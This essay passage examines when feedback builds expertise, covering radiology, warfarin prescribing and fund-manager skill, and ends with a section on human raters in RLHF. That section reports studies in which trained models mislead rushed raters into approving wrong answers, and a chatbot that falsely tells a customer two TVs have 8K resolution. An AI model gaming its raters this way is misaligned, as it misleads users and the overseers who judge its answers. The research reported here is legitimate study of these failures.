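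The pigeons failed at a harder task, judging whether lumps on mammograms were cancerous. They memorised the practice images but could only guess at new ones. Their feedback was as quick and accurate as before, but they apparently could not find a cue that carried over from one image to the next.

There is good evidence that feedback can make people better at narrow visual tasks they can repeat many times. The evidence that it does the same over whole careers is much weaker. Surgeons get more feedback than therapists and seem to gain more from experience, but the jobs differ in so many other ways that feedback may not be the reason.

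Even a skill learned from practice cases may not transfer fully to ordinary work. Practice sets of mammograms contain many cancers, whereas fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) slipped mammograms with known answers into radiologists' normal work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists missed 12% when they read the same scans in a set where half the women had cancer. People apparently look less hard, or demand stronger evidence, when they rarely find anything. A doctor who does well on a practice set may therefore be overconfident in ordinary work.

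### Why feedback can make people worse

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) combined 607 effects of feedback on performance from 131 papers on many kinds of tasks. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41), but made it worse in more than a third of cases.

Kluger and DeNisi attributed this to where feedback directs people's attention. Feedback helps most when it keeps their attention on the task, for example by giving the correct answer or showing how much they have improved since the last attempt. It helps less, and can do harm, when it makes them think about themselves. A trainee who hears that she missed a fracture near the wrist knows where to look next time. If she hears only that she ranks in the bottom tenth of her year, she may worry, give up or dismiss the test. Praise can also distract people from the task, and feedback that included it had smaller benefits.

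The theory fits many of the results, but Kluger and DeNisi called it preliminary, and most of the evidence came from comparing different experiments. Few of those experiments tested whether people still performed better after the feedback stopped.

Doctors can also learn too much from a single vivid case. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous bleeding. In a 2006 study, Choudhry and colleagues found that after a patient on warfarin had a serious bleed, the odds that the patient's doctor would prescribe the drug to later patients fell by 21%. Doctors did not prescribe warfarin more often after a patient who was not taking it had a stroke.

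Both events were accurate feedback, and a single case of either kind provides very little evidence about the drug's risks and benefits. But the doctors reacted only to the harm they seemed to have caused, not to the harm they might have prevented. A doctor who learns this way will prescribe warfarin less and less, even if it would help most of the patients who go without it.

Feedback that affects a person's reputation creates a further problem, because people can improve their figures without improving their work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals then operated on healthier patients, and that severely ill heart patients fared worse. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon often knows about risks that the adjustment leaves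 out, and can protect their record by turning away patients who have them.

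## Stock-picking and the illusion of skill

Investors get better feedback than almost any doctor or therapist. They can see a share's price within seconds and look up what happened to shares they sold or never bought, whereas an employer can't see how rejected applicants would have done. Yet stockbrokers are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Good feedback is little use without valid cues, as in roulette, and competition between investors removes most cues to future share prices.

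### Why public information says little about returns

Suppose a drug company's shares cost $100, and newly published trial results imply that they will soon be worth $130. Anyone who reads the results can make $30 a share by buying at $100, so buyers bid the price up to nearly $130. Someone who reads the results a day later gains accurate information about the company but can't profit from it. After that, the price moves mostly in response to news that nobody has yet.

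This argument has limits. Riskier shares may return more on average because few people would hold them otherwise, so public information can predict that extra return. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody would earn anything from research, so nobody would do it, and prices would stop reflecting the facts. Research must therefore earn some reward, but competition keeps it small.

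In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls asking an investment manager in 1984 who buys a stock when he sells it. The manager waved towards the window, apparently meaning someone much like himself. Kahneman wondered why the buyer and seller, with the same information, should both think the price was wrong.

### Judging a company and judging its price

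Kahneman and Klein suggest that financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed, but that this skill does not extend to judging whether its shares are too cheap. The second task requires knowing something that other investors have missed.

Suppose an analyst correctly predicts that a company's profits will grow by 15%. When the company announces its results, the share price will probably fall if other investors expected 20% growth and rise if they expected 5%. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but it is useful for buying shares only in the second.

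Analysts can check their profit forecasts against published accounts every few months, and the confidence they earn this way may carry over to their predictions of share prices.

### Individual investors

Terrance Odean studied seven years of trading in 10,000 accounts at a brokerage. He looked for cases where an investor sold one share and soon bought another, which suggests that the investor expected the new share to do better. Kahneman reports that over the following year, the shares these investors sold did better than the ones they bought by an average of 3.3 percentage points, even before trading costs.

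Odean and Brad Barber later studied about 66,000 American households from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders had similar returns, so the frequent traders fell behind mainly because of trading costs. In another study, Barber and Odean found that men traded 45% more than women and that trading reduced men's returns more.

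The 3.3-point gap is hard to explain if share prices are completely unpredictable. Investors who chose at random would buy shares that did about as well as the ones they sold. Investors who reliably did worse must have been responding in the wrong way to something that predicted returns. Kahneman describes two such mistakes. Individual investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, although recent winners tend to do better for a while. They also rush to buy shares that are in the news.

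A few individuals do seem to have skill. Barber, Odean and two colleagues examined trading in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006 by day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day. The traders with the best results in one year also did well in the next, but fewer than 1% of day traders could reliably make a profit after costs.

### Twenty-five wealth advisers

A firm that advised very wealthy clients invited Kahneman to speak and gave him the investment results of about 25 advisers for eight consecutive years, which he could examine for evidence of skill. The firm used these results to set most of each adviser's annual bonus.

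If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have ranked near the top year after year. Kahneman correlated the rankings for every pair of years, and the 28 correlations averaged 0.01.

The evening before his talk, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler asked the firm's senior executives to guess the figure. They expected it to be low, but none expected zero. Kahneman and Thaler told them that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill. Nobody disputed the finding, and Kahneman was sure that nobody would act on it. An executive who drove Kahneman to the airport said that he himself had done very well for the firm and nobody could take that away from him. Like the army assessors, the people at the firm found their own experience of careful work more convincing than a statistic.

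The correlation measures differences between advisers, so it would also be zero if all 25 were equally skilled. It could be close to zero even if they differed in skill, as long as luck varied much more, and a calculation shows how easily luck can hide such differences.

### How slowly returns reveal skill

Suppose a manager is skilled enough to beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year. Luck makes the yearly result vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points, so in about two years out of three the manager finishes between 4 points behind the market and 8 points ahead.

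To test whether a record is better than luck would produce, researchers calculate a t-statistic. It is the average lead divided by the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the average. Over n years, the standard error is 6 ÷ √n, so the manager's expected t-statistic is:

t = 2 ÷ (6 ÷ √n) = 2·√n ÷ 6

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2, which a manager with no skill would reach about once in 44 cases. Setting t to 2 gives √n = 6, so n is 36 years.

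| Years | Expected t-statistic | Chance that this manager is behind the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 36 | 2.00 | 2% |

After 36 years, the manager has only a 50% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, because bad luck is as likely as good luck. An 80% chance would take about 73 years. Checking the results every month doesn't help, because the monthly lead is tiny compared with the monthly variation. The manager would still need 432 months, or 36 years, for a 50% chance.

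The last column also gives the chance that a manager with no skill will be at least 2 points a year ahead. Among 1,000 such managers, about 146 would have a ten-year record that good. Each could point to a decade of success and would probably remember the reasoning behind it.

An individual fund manager can't learn much from annual returns. By the time the record is long enough to distinguish skill from luck, the manager is close to retirement, and the companies, competitors and methods have all changed.

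### Luck and skill among thousands of funds

Researchers can learn more by studying many managers at once. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French examined the returns from 1984 to 2006 of more than 3,000 American mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares. With so many funds, some would have excellent records by luck alone, so Fama and French worked out how many to expect.

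The researchers first adjusted every fund's returns so that its average lead over a suitable benchmark was zero. They then drew months at random from the period to create 10,000 artificial histories in which nobody had any skill. In each history they used the same months for every fund, because funds that hold similar shares have good and bad luck at the same time.

After fees, real funds mostly did worse than the artificial ones. Even most of the top records were no better than luck would produce if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before fees, though, the best real records were better than luck alone would produce, and the worst were worse. Fama and French could reproduce this pattern by assuming that managers' true skill varied with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that assumption, about one manager in six is good enough to beat the benchmark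 by more than 1.25 points a year before fees.

This estimate also shows how much to discount a good record. If luck has a standard deviation of 6 points a year, a manager who has outperformed by 2 points a year before fees for ten years probably has a true advantage of only about 0.6 points a year, which is less than a typical fee.

With the same figures, the correlation between managers' results in one year and the next would be about 0.04. Kahneman's sample of 25 advisers was far too small to distinguish this from the 0.01 he found, so his data don't rule out modest differences in skill. But the firm was wrong to base bonuses on a single year's results, since luck would account for about 96% of the variation in those results.

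### How many funds beat the index

Ganti (2026) recounts in *Measuring the Managers* that in 1933 the economist Alfred Cowles tested professional stock market forecasters and concluded that even the best records were probably due to chance. S&P Dow Jones Indices, where Ganti works, has published regular scorecards since 2002. They compare "active" funds, whose managers choose what to buy, with an index, a fixed list of shares or bonds. The company makes its money from indexes, so it has an interest in the result.

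In 2025, 79% of active funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500, an index of about 500 such companies. In the first half of 2026, the figure was 67% (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026, *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*). There have been only three years in the SPIVA scorecards' 25-year history when most of these funds beat the index.

Funds are more likely to trail their index over longer periods. In the first half of 2026, 38% of emerging-market funds trailed theirs, but 88% did over the ten years to the end of 2025. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, while fees add up every year.

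Many funds also close, and S&P counts a closed fund as one that failed to beat the index. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95% of funds that invest in American shares failed to beat the index over the 20 years to 2025, and that only 47% survived. Swedroe recommends index funds, which hold everything in an index, but the figures come from S&P. Closures do not explain the result, because only about one in nine surviving funds beat the index.

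Morningstar, a research company, finds similar results when it compares active funds with real index funds, which also charge fees. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) reports that 25.5% of active funds that buy cheap shares in large companies survived and outperformed index funds over the ten years to mid-2026. The figure was 5% for funds that buy fast-growing large companies and 10.5% for funds that buy a mixture of the two.

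These figures alone do not show that managers lack skill. Investors as a group own the whole market, so before costs their average return must equal the market's. If every manager became twice as good at analysing companies, the average would stay the same. Investors who pay for active management must therefore trail the market on average after costs, unless they gain at the expense of other investors, such as the individuals in Odean's study.

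Comparing funds' results before and after fees helps to separate poor choices from high costs. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*, give both for the ten years to the end of 2025:

| What the fund invests in | Trailed the index before fees | Trailed the index after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Large American companies | 78% | 86% |
| Small American companies | 56% | 76% |
| Emerging markets | 70% | 88% |
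| Medium-term American bonds of good quality | 19% | 56% |

Fees explain little of the failure among large-company funds, but they made a large difference for bond funds, a clear majority of which beat the index before fees and only a minority after. The bond managers may have been skilled, or they may have earned more by buying riskier bonds than those in the index. The comparison is rough because S&P had before-fee figures for fewer funds.

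### Whether winners repeat

If skill matters, funds that do well in one period should tend to do well in the next. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that only 4.5% of the large-company funds in the top half of the rankings for 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% they would expect from chance. They describe this as evidence of luck rather than skill.

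But the same scorecard shows the opposite result over a shorter period. Of the large-company funds in the top half for 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

Both results probably depend on which type of share was doing well. From 2023 to 2025, shares of fast-growing companies in the S&P 500 returned 29% a year, compared with 16% for cheaper "value" shares. In the two years before that, value shares had done better. A fund that specialises in fast-growing companies could therefore rank near the top for three years even if its manager chose badly among them, then drop when their shares fell behind. The rankings reversed in this way. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three years, while only 6% of those that had been in the top quarter stayed there.

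Some of the scorecard's other tests were unlikely to detect skill even if it existed. None of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter for 2021 stayed there for all of the next four years, but fewer than one would be expected to by chance alone.

Ganti and colleagues also say that if results were random, half the winners in one five-year period should win again in the next, and that funds fell well short of this. But many winners could not win again because they had closed or changed their type of investment. Among large-company funds still in the rankings, 53% of the winners from 2016 to 2020 won again in the next five years and 42% of the losers became winners, which might suggest a little skill. Among small-company funds still in the rankings, 20% of the winners won again and 82% of the losers became winners, a reversal that no skill carried from one period to the next would produce.

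The scorecards give investors good reason not to choose a fund for its recent results. They are weaker evidence that managers have no skill, because the rankings mix funds that buy different kinds of shares. Fama and French's method is a better test of skill because it adjusts for these differences.

### Skill that the fund's investors never receive

The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argue that a fund's return is the wrong measure of its manager's skill. They build on a 2004 model by Berk and Richard Green, in which investors give money to successful managers until those managers can no longer beat the market after fees.

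Suppose a manager can find enough bargains to earn $10 million a year more than the same money would earn in an index fund. Bargains are limited, so the manager can't find more of them when the fund grows. If the fund has $200 million and charges 1%, it beats the index by 5 percentage points before fees and 4 after. That return attracts new investors. When the fund reaches $1 billion, the extra $10 million is only 1% of the fund, and all of it goes to the fee.

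A less skilled manager who can find $2 million worth of bargains reaches the same point at $200 million. Investors in both funds then earn exactly what an index fund would pay. The managers' fivefold difference in skill affects the size of their funds and their fees, but not their investors' returns.

In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and van Binsbergen multiplied each fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the amount of money it managed. By this measure the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and the funds that had added the most continued to add more than other funds for up to ten years. Most funds added nothing or lost money, but the better managers controlled most of the money.

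The model explains how skilled managers can have ordinary returns and why good returns tend not to last. It fits less well with how far investors fall behind the index. If they stopped adding money once a fund's advantage had gone, they should match the index after fees. But Swedroe reports that over the 20 years to 2025, funds that invest in American shares trailed the index by an average of 2.59 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points when larger funds are given more weight. Larger funds did better, as Berk and van Binsbergen would expect, but their investors still paid more than the managers' skill was worth.

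The choice of benchmark also affects how well active funds appear to perform. Fama and French found that, before costs, the money in active funds earned about the same as the market. They compared funds with theoretical portfolios that cost nothing to run, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen used index funds that people could have bought at the time. Active funds look better in the second comparison because index funds have costs of their own.

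### Good at buying, bad at selling

Studying managers' individual decisions avoids some of these problems. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) examined more than four million trades made by professional investors between 2000 and 2016. The trades came from 783 portfolios worth $573 million on average.

The researchers judged each sale by comparing the sold share's later return with that of another share chosen at random from the same portfolio. If the sold share rises by 10% in a year while the others rise by 9% on average, the manager would, on average, have done better by selling one of the others. Because both shares come from the same portfolio, a fashion among investors for one type of company affects the comparison much less.

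The shares the managers bought outperformed random purchases by about a percentage point over the next year. But the shares they sold also later outperformed the rest of the portfolio, so selling at random would have earned them between half a point and a point more.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Managers spend most of their time looking for shares to buy, and often sell in a hurry to pay for them. They were much more likely to sell shares that had recently risen or fallen a lot than shares with ordinary returns. Such shares are easy to notice, but a large past price change is a poor reason to sell. The managers showed no such habit when buying.

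The managers' sales were better on days when the company announced its profits. This supports the explanation, since an announcement makes a manager look closely at a share, but it isn't conclusive. Managers also have more information on those days, which could improve their decisions without any change in attention.

Feedback may also play a part. The manager and clients see how a share performs while it is in the portfolio, but it disappears from the reports once the manager sells it. The manager can still look up its price, but has to think of doing so. The researchers did not vary the feedback, so they can't show that its absence causes bad selling. A firm could test this by sending half its managers regular reports on the shares they had sold.

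The managers may not be typical either. The data came from a company that analyses investment decisions for paying clients, and one of the researchers runs the company. Investors who pay for such analysis may be more skilled or more careful than others.

Still, the study helps to explain how skilled people can have ordinary results. A manager who gains a point by buying well, then loses most of it by selling badly, has little left to cover the fee. According to a Morningstar column about an early draft, the typical American share fund does slightly better than its benchmark before expenses and slightly worse after them. This is more favourable to managers than S&P's figures, but the advice for their clients is the same.

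### What kind of environment the market is

Investors can see how every share performed, including those they rejected, and a small investor's purchase hardly affects the price. The stock market is therefore not wicked in the way that the typhoid doctor's ward was. Investors' feedback is accurate but extremely noisy, which is compatible with a kind environment as Hogarth and colleagues define it.

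Some lessons from past share returns are misleading. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academics had found in those returns. The extra returns were 26% lower after the original data ended, and 58% lower after the academics published their findings. The first drop suggests that some of the patterns had been partly luck. The further drop suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. Someone who learned such a pattern from past prices would apply it to a market where it had weakened, so the learning setting and the target setting would be systematically mismatched.

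Describing stock prices as "irregular" is incomplete, because investors' skill is part of what makes them hard to predict. If every investor learns that a certain kind of announcement comes before a rise in price, they buy at once, and the cue stops working for anyone slower. A cloud that signals rain, by contrast, remains just as good a cue after every weather forecaster has learned it.

Kahneman and Klein's description of share prices as a "zero-validity" environment is slightly too strong. Professional managers' purchases, the best day traders' results and ordinary investors' losses all show that some valid cues exist, but these are too weak and change too quickly for most people to learn them from their own returns. An experienced analyst's feeling that a company is in trouble may deserve attention, but a feeling that its shares will fall deserves much less, unless there is reason to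 think that other investors have not noticed the trouble.

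## What people who rate AI answers can learn from their work

People who rate AI answers often have plenty of cues to an answer's quality but may never find out whether it was right, whereas investors get accurate feedback but have few valid cues.

### How ratings train an AI system

Developers use these ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the original model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well.

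Developers need the reward model because training takes far more scores than people could supply. In the usual version, the difference between two answers' scores, a and b, predicts which one raters will choose:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

The predicted chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead.

The formula predicts what raters will choose, whether or not the raters are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between what the developer wants (such as a correct answer), what raters approve of, and what the reward model predicts they will approve of.

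Random mistakes by raters do limited damage. If 60 raters in 100 choose the correct answer and the rest choose the wrong one by mistake, the reward model still learns to score the correct answer higher. But if 60 choose a wrong answer because it sounds more certain, the model learns to give higher scores to answers that sound certain.

### Time limits, guidelines and checks

Raters range from low-paid contractors to specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms that hire programmers, lawyers and investment bankers to train AI models and can pay them $150 an hour or more.

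Many raters work fast. In 2023, contractors who checked answers from Google's chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes for each. Under their guidelines, they were to rely on what they knew or a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the instructions: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper report in which a later Google rater said her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words.

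Raters don't always know the subject of the answers they rate. Google's contractors were once told to skip questions outside their expertise, but Android Authority describes a report that this rule had changed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 American data workers, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. A union helped run the survey, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for all raters.

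According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google has said that its contractors' ratings help measure its systems but do not directly affect its models. These accounts therefore describe raters' working conditions better than they describe the data that trained any particular model.

Companies publish little about how they check raters, but researchers who employ people for similar work often explain their methods. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 16 students corrected examples that an AI model had extracted from research papers. They practised on 50 examples, had to show a low enough error rate, and could earn bonuses for good work. They could also check their work against the original papers rather than relying only on each other's opinions.

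Other checks rely on agreement between people. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of AI systems and misinformation, a third person graded 20 replies, including ten on which the first two graders already agreed. The third grader did not know that those ten were a check. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), the researchers practised together until two of them labelled English answers consistently. People who labelled answers in other languages saw the lead researcher's labels first but could override them.

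### Cues and practice

Some cues do indicate a good answer, such as whether a program handles a difficult input without crashing or whether a quotation appears in the cited document. But raters need time to find such cues. With only three minutes, they may have to judge by what they can see at a glance, such as length and tone. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. A time limit can therefore leave raters relying on less valid cues.

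Raters get plenty of practice. Workers in the union survey were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. At 15 minutes an answer, that would come to about 5,800 answers in 50 weeks, more than the number of comparable decisions many doctors or managers make in a year. But the answers may cover law one hour and chemistry the next, so a rater may see few cases of any one kind. Futurism reports that guidelines change rapidly, so a rater may also have to unlearn a standard.

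### Feedback from labels and colleagues

Feedback is the weakest of the three conditions. A rater who approves advice about a tax deadline doesn't find out whether the user missed the deadline. The rater may learn only whether the rating matched colleagues' ratings or a reference label, the rating the organisation treats as correct. Such feedback can be immediate and clear, but it directly teaches raters to predict those ratings. Learning to predict them improves a rater's judgement of answers only to the extent that those ratings are right.

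Suppose a company tests raters on 100 answers, and 20 of its reference labels are wrong because the people who wrote them believed answers that sounded authoritative but were false. A rater who spots every error will match only 80 labels, while one who learns to share the label writers' taste will match all 100 and misjudge 20 answers. If the company dismisses everyone who matches fewer than 85% of the labels, it will dismiss the more accurate rater.

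Wen and colleagues' experiment on programming provides some evidence that raters share mistakes in this way. Different raters' verdicts on the same programs correlated at 0.63, but raters' verdicts correlated with the results of a full set of tests at only 0.49. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Something besides correctness must have led them to agree, and one likely cause is that they checked programs in similar ways. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, whereas the full set had about 34, including harder ones.

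Agreement can still be a good guide if people make different mistakes. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68 answers in 100 and be right about 64 of those, or 94%. A label they agreed on would be more accurate than either rater alone, and somebody who learned to predict it would learn a good deal about the answers.

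An answer key made only of labels that raters agree on may leave out the hardest cases. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) used human coders' labels to choose AI models that would label nearly 18,000 conversational turns. For most kinds of label, the two coders agreed on between 86% and 96% of the items, and the answer key contained only those. This makes the key more reliable, but an AI model or a person could do well on it and still do badly on the cases where the coders disagreed.

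Labels also improve when people check them carefully. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), two people judged an AI model's reasoning in each case, and a second round of checking led the researchers to revise 65 annotations across 106 cases. Raters given feedback based on the first round would have learned many errors, but the second round shows that an organisation can find and correct at least some of them.

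The argument that raters learn to match the labels rather than to judge answers well is therefore strongest where the people who write the labels miss the same errors as the raters. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train some raters on labels with known errors and others on correct labels, then compare the two groups on new answers.

### Learning from the true answer

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of accurate feedback on a simpler judgment. In the experiment, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of short texts, one written by a person and the other by the AI model GPT-4o. They judged which was which in 17 pairs, not counting a few attention checks, and said how sure they were each time. About half, chosen at random, saw the correct answer after each pair, while the others saw their results only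 at the end.

People who got immediate feedback were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for people who didn't. With feedback, their odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% from each pair to the next. Without it, they did not clearly improve. Some people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, apparently because they kept using a rule that led them to the wrong answer.

Participants tended to follow one such rule, that a person had written the more readable text, but they found the AI's text more readable in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this mistaken belief but did not remove it.

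People with and without feedback were about equally confident on average. When they were surest, those without feedback were right less than half the time, while those with feedback did well. However, a fuller analysis found no clear overall link between confidence and accuracy in the group with feedback.

In the study by Milička and colleagues, people who often used AI were no better at recognising its writing than people who seldom did, so exposure had not taught them to recognise it. The study is good evidence that people can learn in a single session when they are told the correct answers. It is weaker evidence about rating, because recognising who wrote a text is different from judging whether it is correct. Milička and colleagues also didn't test whether the skill lasted once the feedback stopped.

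### When raters can't check an answer

Wen and colleagues' 2024 paper became a well-known warning about RLHF because the researchers tested real people. In one task, an AI model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could write tests for it. The researchers compared the models' answers before and after RLHF.

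| Task | Wrong answers that raters approved, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made raters more likely to approve their answers. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so they weren't trying less hard.

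In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments and reported serious problems. In the reading task, the program had cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write answers that sound convincing.

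Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the reading task, but gave both models the whole story, used a newer AI model and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near 50%. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts alone can't explain it.

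Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because raters often can't check long documents. This fairly describes a rater with three minutes, but it doesn't justify training a model to answer questions about a story it can't see. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues' results still show that people in a hurry can be fooled by persuasive wrong answers, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

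Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a related problem with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but customers had to ask about them. During training, another AI model played the customers and rated the chatbot. When this model gave its ratings before finding out whether a purchase met the customer's needs, training raised the chatbot's ratings but made the purchases worse. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did.

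Liang and colleagues then trained another version in which the simulated customer saw a likely outcome before giving a rating. They tested both versions on 200 people:

| Measure | Rated before the outcome | Rated after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret about the purchase | 64% | 23% |

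People's first ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots. A rater reading the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one until they learned the outcome.

The purchases were imaginary, each customer had one clear requirement, and the outcome was available immediately. Most advice is harder to check. The experiment also used an AI model in place of human raters during training, so it shows what happens if raters behave as that model did. Still, the result fits Chandna and colleagues' finding that training produced better answers when the source of the reward had the information needed to check them.

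### Experts who check an AI judge

People increasingly use AI to help them rate answers. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators checked whether labels correctly marked the errors in solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They used a Gemini model to help verify their judgments and make them more consistent. This could improve accuracy, but people who consult the same AI may also come to share its mistakes.

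In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, said how much they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. After they removed unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained.

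The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the AI's correct scores, so they could partly tell good scores from bad ones. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were off by four points, the largest possible gap.

The experts revised only 17% of their scores after seeing a correct AI score and 21% after seeing a planted error. This caution protected them from bad advice, but they also often ignored good advice. On average, seeing the AI's unaltered scores reduced the experts' errors from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This may overstate the gain, because the researcher who decided the correct scores had seen the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own earlier scores, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

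The experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI helped, but agreement would probably have risen even if the comments had been misleading, since everyone saw the same ones.

One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, although cells copy their DNA earlier, during interphase. The AI judge noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge it. A reference label based on these experts would have rewarded raters for missing the error. They agreed because they lacked the same knowledge, so adding more people like them would not have helped. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that most researchers use only one to five raters per item.

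### Where developers can build in good feedback

For some tasks, an organisation can show raters whether they were right by running a program against thorough tests, checking a sum against the correct answer, or comparing a summary with the original document. The rater would first give a verdict and a level of confidence, then see the result and the reason for any mistake. Radiologists train in a similar way when they practise on old scans with known diagnoses.

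The check used to give raters feedback has to be more accurate than the raters themselves. A program that passes two easy tests may still fail on large numbers or empty inputs, so raters given feedback from those tests would learn to approve it. The practice answers should also include persuasive errors, since raters would learn little about detecting these from practice on obvious errors.

This kind of feedback is easiest to provide on tasks where raters are least needed, because a developer who has tests good enough to teach a rater can also use them to reward the AI directly. The best reason to train raters on checkable answers is to prepare them to judge similar answers that nobody has checked, such as a program that has no tests yet. The organisation would have to confirm that the skill carries over by having raters judge some new programs and then testing those programs.

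Many AI answers raise questions that no test can settle, such as whether an apology strikes the right tone or whether someone should leave a secure job. A company can still write reference labels for these answers, and the feedback will look the same on the rater's screen as it does for answers that can be tested. But each label will be somebody's judgment, so matching it will show only that the rater shares that judgment.

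### Cues that stop working

Even a rater who gets accurate feedback can end up relying on outdated cues, because training changes the answers. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that 80% of correct answers include a source, compared with 30% of wrong ones. An answer with a source then has a 73% chance of being correct, so raters have good reason to favour it. The reward model learns this preference, and training makes the AI add sources to almost everything. If 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones now include a source, the chance falls to 51%, and the cue is almost useless.

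A rater gains experience with last year's model, the learning setting, and applies it to this year's model, the target setting. The two settings differ systematically because training removes the signs of error that raters notice and penalise. Investors similarly make a pattern less useful when they all trade on it.

Wen and colleagues saw this happen in their programming task. Before RLHF, wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards some passed every test. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, and were harder to read. The problems in the training setup may have exaggerated these changes, since a limit on program length could have encouraged dense code.

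Cues can also become outdated when no one is trying to please raters. Milička and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people found it harder to recognise text from GPT-3 than from the older GPT-2. Errors may also become rarer as models improve, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they seldom see, as the radiologists did when few scans showed cancer.

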